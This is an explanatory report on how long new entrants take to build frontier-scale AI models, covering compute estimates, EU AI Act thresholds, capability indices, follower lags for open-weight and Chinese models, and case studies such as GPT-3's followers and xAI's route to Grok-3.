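# How long new entrants take to train a frontier-scale AI model, and who could be next

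## What counts as a frontier-scale model and as a new entrant

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models released by a given date. A single model can draft a contract, explain a proof and write software, whereas earlier AI systems each did one job. A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, makes most frontier models. Some organisations with no leading model have built one close to the frontier within about two years of starting, while others have taken longer and spent a lot of money without succeeding.

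How long entry takes depends a great deal on definitions. A company that trains a very large but mediocre model has entered if the standard is size, but not if it is performance. A company that spent its first year on something else looks slower when measured from its founding than from when it hired its first AI researchers.

### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers collect trillions of tokens of text (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce that error. The parameters come to encode grammar and facts because these improve the predictions,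 without anyone programming them in.

A pretrained model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This stage used to be a small addition, but it matters much more in recent "reasoning" models, which write out long workings before they answer.

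Training a frontier-scale model takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. The study estimates that a leading training run takes two to four months, after three to twelve months of planning the infrastructure.

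### Estimating training compute

The usual measure of a model's scale is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in its training. For most language models a short formula gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working back through the model to find the corrections costs about twice as much, so four more. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

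6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

The formula leaves out some of the computation, chiefly the part that grows with the length of each text, but this is usually a small share. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, about 6% apart. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters go into the formula. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, therefore takes about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion.

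One can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. That fraction is typically 30–50% in large runs, according to *Estimation*, part of the documentation for the research organisation Epoch AI's public database of AI models. An H100 chip peaks near 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a run on the scale of GPT-3 would take 100 H100s about three months, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 3,200 of them the same time.

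Often neither calculation is possible, because the developer has disclosed too little. Epoch AI then estimates compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test questions) with those of models whose compute is public. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even the figures that Epoch AI labels "confident" are accurate only to within a factor of three, and the "speculative" ones to within a factor of thirty, so a twofold difference between two estimates usually means very little.

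### Three tests of frontier scale

The simplest test is a fixed amount of compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can contest this by arguing that its model is less capable than that. A fixed threshold is practical because a developer can work out before training starts whether its model will exceed it, but the threshold becomes outdated as the frontier advances.

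This has already happened once, at a lower level. GPT-3 was one of the largest models in the world in 2020. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of March 2024, and 42 of those dated from 2023 alone. At 10^25 the same thing is now under way. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above that line, plus another 22 that it could not rule out. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, is on the list. Five of the 33 show the drift:

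| Model (developer) | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^25 | Size against the largest estimated run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 | the largest |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection AI) | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 | about a half |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | about three quarters |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 | the largest |
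| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 | about a fortieth |

Inflection-2 and Pangu Ultra reached the same threshold seventeen months apart, with almost the same training compute. In 2023 that was half the compute of the largest run with a published estimate, but by 2025 it was only a fortieth.

Erben and colleagues estimate that the compute used in leading training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be only a sixteenth to a twenty-fifth of the largest run in two years, so an organisation that takes two years to reach a fixed threshold will have met a much easier target than matching the frontier. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations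 in the law as of 27 July 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens more models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

Comparing a model with the largest training runs of its own day removes the drift, because the threshold rises as those runs grow. Epoch AI classes a model as "frontier" if it ranked in the top five by training compute at its release. Erben and colleagues describe a variant that sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. Both definitions depend on figures that leading developers seldom publish. A place in the top five also depends partly on what else has been released recently, and a single company can take three of the places with three huge models.

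A deeper objection is that any compute test favors developers who use more compute, even if an efficient developer gets the same performance from less. DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's benchmark method, which did not use that figure, put it at 4.6 × 10^24, so the model performed like one trained with more than four times its compute. This is one model, and the gap is within the method's margin of error, but it is in the direction one would expect for an efficient follower.

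The remaining criterion is capability. A model passes if, when released, it performs at least as well as the best published model of about six months earlier. Suppose the best published model scored 100 in January, 105 in April and 110 in July, and a newcomer releases its first model in October. If it scores 107, the newcomer is three months behind, because no published model reached that level before July. If it scores 105, it only matches April's model, so it is six months behind and just passes. If it scores 99, it is nine months behind and fails.

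The six-month limit is a judgement call. Six months is roughly the length of one long training run, so a model within the limit is about one run behind the leader. A stricter or looser limit would change how some cases are classified.

Capability is the main test below, alongside compute where a usable estimate exists. Erben and colleagues say that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, as models do more of their computation while answering and learn from data generated by other models. They still regard compute as the best proxy available to regulators before a model is in use, which seems right, but a proxy is unnecessary when looking back at finished models. The AI Act also calls for capability benchmarks to supplement its compute threshold (European Commission, *Recital 111*). Where Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, the compute estimate is not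 independent evidence of capability.

### What the two capability indices measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI produces the index and keeps results for more than 40 evaluations. The method estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, so models can be compared even if they haven't taken all the same tests. This makes the index suitable for comparisons over several years, as older tests become too easy to separate new models.

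The firm Artificial Analysis publishes the other index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests that the firm runs itself. The firm replaces tests as models master them, and each new version shifts the scores, so a 50 on one version isn't equivalent to a 50 on the next. The index is therefore useful for ranking models at about the same date, but it can't measure progress across versions.

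Both have a weakness that especially matters for newcomers. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests. They can also train it on the outputs of a stronger model, a method called distillation, which may raise its test scores more than its performance on unfamiliar work. New entrants have a strong incentive to do both because they need to prove they can compete. Lags based on an index therefore probably make new entrants look somewhat better than they are, though it is hard to say by how much.

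### Who is a new entrant, and when the clock starts

A new entrant is an organisation that had never trained a frontier-scale model before the attempt being counted. A company that once kept up with the frontier, fell behind and rebuilt its team counts as a restart, because it begins with staff, data and chips that a new entrant lacks.

The organisation must also have trained the model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and adjust it with little compute. Epoch AI's compute totals include the training of any model that a developer builds on, so an adjusted copy of Llama 3.1 405B would have a very large total even if the developer had added little. The European Commission considers a company that modifies a model to be the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Although this is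 a legal rule rather than a technical finding, it is a reasonable rough guide to whose model it is.

Choosing the starting date is a bigger problem. Suppose a firm incorporates in January 2023 to sell translation software. It forms a team to build a large model in January 2024, announces the plan in April, receives its first big order of chips in September, and releases a frontier-scale model in July 2025. Its entry time is 30 months if counted from its founding, 18 from when it formed the team, 15 from the announcement, and 10 from when the chips arrived.

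A company's founding date is easy to document, but counting from it can include years of unrelated work. It makes no sense for an old company like Meta, which was founded in 2004, because Llama 3.1 405B would then have taken twenty years. The date the team formed is closest to the real start, though outsiders often learn of it late and have to infer it from hires. A public announcement has an exact date, but the company chooses it and may already have been working quietly for months. A first large chip purchase shows that the company has committed serious money, but planning comes before it, many newcomers rent their chips, and the contracts are often secret.

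The sensible start date is founding for start-ups that set out to build frontier-scale models, and team formation or public announcement for everyone else. An entry time means little unless its start date is given with it. The timetable in Erben and colleagues has three to twelve months of planning and two to six months of training, a total of five to eighteen months before any hiring or post-training. A claimed entry time of four months is therefore most likely measured from the wrong date, or the model was built on another developer's parameters.

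Entry time is easy to confuse with lag, the months between a leader reaching a capability level and a follower reaching the same level. The newcomer that scored 107 had a lag of three months, but it might have taken one year or six to reach that score. Measured lags are much easier to find than entry times, but a lag of a few months doesn't mean a newcomer needs only a few months. Lags exclude the time before a follower had anything to release, as well as every would-be follower that never released anything.

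### Counting the attempts that fail

The base rate of entry is the share of comparable past attempts that succeeded within a given time. For five hypothetical attempts, for example, it could be the share that succeeded within 24 months.

| Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Frontier-scale model after 18 months |
| B | Frontier-scale model after 24 months |
| C | Gave up after 20 months |
| D | Gave up after 30 months |
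| E | Still working after 19 months |

Someone who studies only the companies with frontier models would count A and B, and find a success rate of 100% and an average entry time of 21 months. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. Including C and D lowers the success rate to 50%.

E is a censored case, meaning we know only that its entry time, if it ever has one, is more than 19 months. Counting E as a failure gives a success rate of two in five, or 40%, while counting it as a success by month 24 gives 60%. A standard method from medical statistics avoids this guess by counting E only for the time it was observed. Each attempt starts with a weight of one fifth. At 19 months, E's weight is divided equally among the three attempts still running, B, C and D, which gain a fifteenth each. The two successes by month 24, A and B, then have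 weights of three fifteenths and four fifteenths, so the estimate is seven fifteenths, or 47%. This assumes that E's prospects are like those of the other attempts that had lasted 19 months. The choice of method hardly matters with so few cases, because a conventional 95% interval around two successes in five attempts extends from about 5% to 85%.

Real failures are harder to find than C and D, because public databases list models rather than attempts. Epoch AI built its list of models above 10^25 FLOP from the releases of leading developers, the top of the leaderboards and the most-downloaded open models. An organisation that ran out of money before it trained anything cannot appear on it. Rahman and colleagues add that some developers may train large models and never announce them. A fair count has to start with attempts at their launch, using funding rounds, company statements and government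 programmes, and track each one to its outcome. It will still miss unpublicised attempts. More of those probably failed than succeeded, so a base rate of success from public sources is likely to be too high.

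## How long followers take to match a leading model

Estimates of how long followers take to match a leading model range from about two months to nearly two years. Researchers have measured many of these lags because both models are published and their dates are known. Some studies follow what happened after one famous model appeared, and others track the whole field on an index. Much of the variation reflects real differences between periods and companies, but a good part of it comes from how the lag is calculated.

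### GPT-3 and its followers

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, Rethink Priorities, 2022) gives the most detailed history of how the ability to build models like GPT-3 spread. It covers the two years after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, using case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was a dense network (one that uses all its parameters for every token), learned by predicting the next token, and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Seven of the nine models met that definition, and the other two were clearly weaker.

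How long DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, took to surpass GPT-3 depends on which dates one uses. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Few outsiders knew about Gopher until DeepMind published it in December 2021, 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published about nine months earlier than it did, and OpenAI about four months earlier. Counting from when OpenAI could first have published, Gopher took about 11 months.

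DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but in Cottier's account it was held back because it had not yet realised how useful very large language models would be. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, told him that DeepMind had begun scaling up before GPT-3 appeared and that GPT-3 gave the work an organisational push. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had kept its results secret, another developer would have taken about six months to discover something equivalent, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

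A deliberate copy took much longer. Cottier defined a replication as a model trained from scratch with the same architecture, whose benchmark results differ from the original's by no more than 2%. The first explicit attempt that he judged successful was OPT-175B, which Meta released in May 2022, after 23 months. It was also far cheaper than the original:

| Cottier's estimates (90% intervals in brackets) | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) |
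|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| Total compute cost, with trials and early experiments | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's total was about an eighth of OpenAI's. Newer chips explain much of the difference, since the Nvidia A100s that Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s used for GPT-3. By then, other groups had also published methods and free software for large training runs. Meta could have spent even less, because researchers had since found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Cottier estimates that this would cut the compute cost of a GPT-3 equivalent by a further factor of about three.

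Cottier estimates that the project itself took only 78 days of the 23 months, including 33 days of training. Another four months passed between the end of training and the paper, so Meta seems to have started about 16 months after GPT-3 came out. The long lag mostly shows that nobody with the means had tried to copy GPT-3 and publish the result.

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, made the only other explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 that Cottier knew of. A cloud company gave EleutherAI free computing power for its GPT-NeoX project, which produced a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. The project had not fully replicated GPT-3 when he wrote.

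Cottier was 85% confident that all the publicly known GPT-3-like models of those two years came from companies with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, or from such companies working with universities or state bodies. He knew of none that academics, very small companies, independent groups or state laboratories had built alone. The main obstacle was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of experienced people. He estimated that an organisation with about $10 million for compute needed only about four people with two years of collective experience in training billion-parameter models. An organisation with $2 million would have to make almost no mistakes, and only the top three to seven laboratories had the staff and hardware for that.

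OPT-175B does not count as an entry to the frontier. It matched a two-year-old model when Gopher, a better model, had been public for five months, so it would fail a six-month capability test badly.

### Reasoning models and AlphaFold 2

Later followers moved faster. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, released a preview of its reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on 28 November, eleven weeks later. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview.

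Those dates show when the followers had a working model of the same kind, but matching the leader's performance took somewhat longer. Epoch AI gives the full version of o1, released in December 2024, an ECI of 142.8. DeepSeek's updated R1, released five months later in May 2025, has almost the same score, 142.2.

Both companies were already training large language models when o1 appeared, so they only had to add a new stage of training. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, its general-purpose model of December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that R1 took 4.0 × 10^24, including V3's training. About 85% of R1's compute therefore went into V3, which DeepSeek needed anyway. A newcomer without such a model would have had to train one first.

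A case from biology looks similar. In November 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Around seven months later, when DeepMind had described its method only in outline, David Baker's group at the University of Washington released RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but didn't equal it. Cottier never saw academics do this alone with language models. The most likely reason for the difference is cost, since predicting protein shapes took far less computing power than GPT-3. Baker's group had also worked on the problem since the 1990s, so although it lagged DeepMind by only seven months, its entry into the field took much longer.

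### Open-weight and Chinese models on the ECI

Case studies depend on someone choosing the cases, and people tend to choose the memorable ones. An index gives a running average instead. Epoch AI has used the ECI for this several times, twice for open-weight models and once for Chinese models. The average lags range from three and a half to seven months:

| Followers | Period | Average lag | When a follower counts as level |
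|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | The difference is not statistically significant |
| Best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months | The follower comes out ahead in at least 5% of resamples |
| Best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 6 months | The follower has the higher score outright |
| Best Chinese models | 2023 to the end of 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | The scores are within one point |

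The gap varied widely around the first average. Epoch AI rounds that average to three months in its headline and gives a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. Then, for a few weeks in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B matched the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China. The longest Chinese lag was 14 months and ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. At the time of the comparison, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, passed o3 with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

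Open-weight models trail by three or four months and Chinese models by seven, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference comes from Llama 3.1 405B, an American model that shortened the average lag for open-weight models but not for Chinese ones. The rest probably comes from differences in method. For the open-weight models in 2023–2025, Epoch AI averaged over levels of capability and treated any statistically insignificant difference as a tie. For the Chinese models, it averaged over days and counted a tie only within one point. Under the one-point rule, a follower often has to release another model before it counts as level, and averaging over days gives more weight to long waits between releases.

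The lag in a single field can differ from the overall lag. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, recent open-weight models performed like closed models four to seven months older. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. On a set of 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. The gap was a little longer on extended exercises. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. All of these lags are longer than the open-weight average from before 2026, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

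### Turning points into months

For early 2026 Epoch AI also gives the gap in points: the best open-weight model was on average 8 ECI points below the best model of any kind, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, which gives

8 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 6.4 months

The interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to a lag of 5.6 to 8.8 months. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the frontier has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would make the central figure 6.9 months. However, its matching of release dates gives a lag of only four months.

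Most of the difference comes from what counts as a match. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are noisy, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. The open-weight model counts as a match if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is lenient, because a model that is probably worse can still pass. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher outright raises the average lag from four months to six, which accounts for two months of the 2.4-month difference.

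The remainder comes from leaders advancing in jumps. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with an ECI of 151.6. The leader at the time was GPT-5.4 Pro with 157.7, a gap of 6.1 points, or 4.9 months at 15 points a year. The lag by release dates was nearly the same, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 five months earlier. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4. The gap widened to 7.8 points, or 6.2 months, while the lag by release dates grew by three days.

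Converting the leader's current lead in points into months assumes that the leaders improve at a steady rate. Matching dates measures the time since the leaders were last at the follower's level. The two methods agree only while the leaders improve at the assumed rate, and that rate has changed over longer periods. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. At the earlier pace, an 8-point gap would have meant about a year.

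The six-month figure is the best one for judging entry, because a 5% chance of being as good as a leading model isn't enough to pass the capability test. By this stricter measure, the best open-weight models of early 2026 were about at the test's six-month limit.

### Individual developers

The same conversion works for single companies. One draws a straight line through the frontier's ECI scores since April 2024, finds the date at which the line passed a company's best score, and counts the months since. A company's lag then grows by a month every month until it releases something better. The smallest and largest lags up to February 2026 were:

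| Developer | Smallest lag, in months | Largest lag, in months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
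| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

A negative number means that the company's model was above the line when it came out.

Even OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have at times been five to seven months behind the frontier, usually just before a release. Anthropic went from its largest lag to its smallest within a month, and DeepSeek went from 11.9 months behind to 1.8 between December 2024 and January 2025. A company's lag at any one time therefore depends as much on its release schedule as on its ability, so the fairest time to measure it is the day of a release.

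All eight companies came within six months of the leaders at least once, but staying that close was harder. Mistral and Meta were closest in July 2024, then fell further behind for a year and a half. Meta recovered in April 2026, when Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt programme, scored 155.1, according to Epoch AI. The leaders had passed that level only two months earlier.

### The count of leading laboratories in July 2026

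The number of laboratories near the frontier seemed to triple in the summer of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported on 17 July that six laboratories had a model scoring above 50 on its Intelligence Index, up from two in early June. Anthropic led with 60, followed by OpenAI with 59, Moonshot with 57, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) with 54, and Z.ai and Meta with 51 each.

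The "two" in that comparison is doubtful. On 30 April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed six laboratories with scores above 50: OpenAI (60), Google and Anthropic (57 each), Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi (54 each), and DeepSeek (52). Yet in July the firm wrote that until June only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached 51. Both can't be true on the same scale, so Artificial Analysis almost certainly moved to a harder version of the index in between.

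Four companies, SpaceXAI, Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai, did release models within nine points of the leader in those six weeks. The best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was three points behind. But the starting number depends on where 50 fell on the new scale. A threshold of 45 might have shown little change, and a threshold of 55 would have left three laboratories above it. All four companies had also released large models at least ten months earlier, so the number of organisations able to train one didn't change.

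Artificial Analysis's *AI Trends* page now offers a better way to track such changes. It compares countries over time on a separate "Progress Index", which uses a statistical method from the same family as the ECI's.

### How far to trust the measured lags

Different indices can give very different lags for the same model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), compares Kimi K3 with the American models just above and just below it. K3's lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, for which scaling01 calculated a preliminary score from early results. K3 would pass the six-month test on either index, but someone who saw only the first result would think China had almost caught up.

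DeepSeek-V3 fails the test on the Artificial Analysis index, which in this case gives the longer lag, but passes comfortably on the ECI. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matches each open-weight model with the earliest closed model that has the same Artificial Analysis score, and puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, 9.8 months behind. On the ECI, V3 scored 132.3, and by Epoch AI's figures the first models to beat that were o1-preview and o1-mini, released only three and a half months before V3. One likely reason for the difference is that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the current Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, and developers in 2024 weren't yet training much for such work. The ECI therefore seems the fairer measure of an older model.

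Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and that none was a serious test of mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, its own difficult mathematics benchmark, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

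Tuning to popular tests can make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and suspects this is because developers of open-weight models optimise harder for the public ones. The gap looks nearly twice as wide on some private tests as on public ones. Those results may exaggerate it, since testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose copies don't always perform as well as the original.

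Practical use is another check, though a subjective one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" must be an exaggeration, but if they are roughly right, R1's short measured lag overstated how close DeepSeek was, and the more recent short lags are better evidence that followers are close.

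Leading companies also delay releasing their models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, but its employees had been using the model, or an early form of it, since 24 February. It has no official ECI score, but scaling01 estimates 161. Including it would have widened Kimi K2.6's gap in April from 6.1 points to 9.4 points, which converts to 7.5 months. The lag by release dates would have stayed at five months because other models had already passed K2.6's level. Such delays affect the gap in points more than the lag by release dates, but they affect both when every model is held for a while before release. Followers also delay their releases, which partly offsets the effect.

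There are smaller errors in the other direction. In October 2025, Epoch AI noted that the newest open-weight models had too few test results for an ECI score, which made the gap look larger than it was at the time.

Published estimates probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models. For the best open-weight models in 2026, a lag of five to eight months seems more reasonable than three or four. This range is a judgement, and the private tests that would settle it cover only a few models.

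All these averages also describe the best follower on each date, which may be a different company every few months. Of the 324 open-weight models that yaroslavvb tracked, only 23 beat every open-weight model before them. The other 301 were further behind, though many were small models that weren't built to compete at the frontier. A typical organisation trying to follow the leaders should expect a longer lag than these averages.

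### Why a short lag does not mean a short entry time

Simple arithmetic connects the two quantities. Suppose a company starts work on one date, the leaders reach some level of capability on another, and the company reaches the same level later with its first frontier-scale model. Then

entry time = lag + time the company had already been working when the leaders got there

The last term can be large. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March 2026 on the Artificial Analysis index, with a lag of 3.4 months. But Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had built GLM-130B with Tsinghua University by August 2022, and Cottier thought that model was probably better than GPT-3. So Z.ai had been training large models for at least three and a half years when GPT-5.4 came out. That isn't its entry time, because GLM-5.2 may not have been its first frontier-scale model, but it shows that a lag of a few months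 can follow years of work.

The term can also be negative, as with OPT-175B. Meta began work on it about 16 months after GPT-3 appeared, so only about seven months of the 23-month lag were spent on work and waiting to publish. Those seven months are a poor guide to how long a newcomer would take, because Meta already had an AI laboratory and a large supply of chips.

Once a company is running, its lag depends mainly on how fast it can turn a new idea into a finished model, because it already has a trained team, working software, data, a cluster of chips and often a recent model to build on. A newcomer has to acquire all of that first. In the schedule given by Erben and colleagues, planning and training take five to eighteen months, not counting hiring, which is longer than most of the lags measured in 2026.

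Short lags are still encouraging for newcomers in one respect, because if several companies can match a new capability within half a year, the leaders' secrets can't be keeping many others out for long. Some of those followers had help from distillation, which a newcomer could use too. The harder problem is that the leading models keep improving while the newcomer gets ready. The commentator scaling01 makes a similar point with a forward-looking lag, the time a follower will need to match today's best model. Chinese models were about six months behind in July 2026 by scaling01's trend lines, but were projected to match Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

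The gap is even larger for a new entrant. If it needs 24 months to release its first model and can be six months behind the leaders at that point, the model has to match what the leaders will have 18 months after the entrant starts. If the leaders improve by 15 ECI points a year, that is 22 or 23 points above the best model at the start. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is only slightly larger.

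## Start-ups founded to build frontier models

At least five start-ups that set out to build their own large models have passed the six-month capability test: xAI and Anthropic in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. The French company Mistral also qualifies, but this report covers it with the national projects. DeepSeek took about a year and a half from its founding, xAI a little under two years, Anthropic two to two and a half, Moonshot about three, and Z.ai about seven.

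### xAI, from incorporation to Grok-3

Elon Musk incorporated X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March 2023, the formation date given in *Filing History* (2023), an extract from SilverFlume, the state's business portal. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that the filing listed him as the sole director. He presented the company to the public on 12 July. By then, its website listed twelve men, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind (Fortune, 2023).

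Many accounts, including *xAI*, a profile for investors by Zou (2026), give July 2023 as the founding date, which makes xAI look four months quicker. Neither date quite matches the start of the work. Musk must have recruited the researchers before 12 July, but xAI says it trained its first prototype only after the announcement.

The prototype, Grok-0, had 33 billion parameters. Grok-1 came out in November 2023 after four months of development. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) carries the date 3 November, while VentureBeat (2023) puts Musk's post about the release on 5 November. xAI called Grok-1 a "frontier" model, but its own results put it well behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost eight months earlier. Grok-1.5 closed much of the gap:

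| Test (scores in %) | Grok-1, November 2023 | Grok-1.5, March 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 73.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K (simple word problems in mathematics) | 62.9 | 90 | 92.0 |
| MATH (harder school mathematics) | 23.9 | 50.6 | 42.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 63.2 | 74.1 | 67 |

These tests are on the web, and xAI admitted that its training data might have included some of the questions. It therefore also marked several models by hand on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, which came out after xAI had collected that data. GPT-4 scored 68%, Grok-1 59% and Anthropic's Claude 2 55%.

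Grok-1 clearly fails the capability test. Grok-1.5 is harder to judge, because the leading model six months before its release was still GPT-4. Grok-1.5 scored below GPT-4 on MMLU, the broadest of the four benchmarks, so it is safer not to count it.

xAI passed the fixed compute test with Grok-2 in August 2024, 17 months after incorporation and 13 after the announcement. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, reports that xAI used about 15,000 H100 chips, and Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

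Grok-2 may also have passed the capability test. On Epoch AI's trend line, xAI was furthest behind in April 2025, by 11.5 months. It had launched Grok-3 in February, but outside developers had to wait for access, so the April figure most likely reflects Grok-2's score. The frontier had passed that score around the end of April 2024, so Grok-2 would have been less than four months behind when it came out. The score could also belong to an improved Grok-2 released in December 2024, which would have been more than seven months behind. Grok-3 is the first xAI model that passes without much doubt.

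xAI launched Grok-3 late on Monday 17 February 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025), although the company's own page has the date 19 February. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 15 times Grok-2's, and Epoch AI has no earlier model above 10^26 in its database. xAI trained it on Colossus, a new cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster performs about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run would have taken

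4.6 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) ≈ 1.15 × 10^7 seconds, or 133 days

Colossus came online at the start of September 2024, 168 days before the launch. xAI must have begun the main run within weeks, and could hardly have finished it much sooner. Musk had hoped for a release by December.

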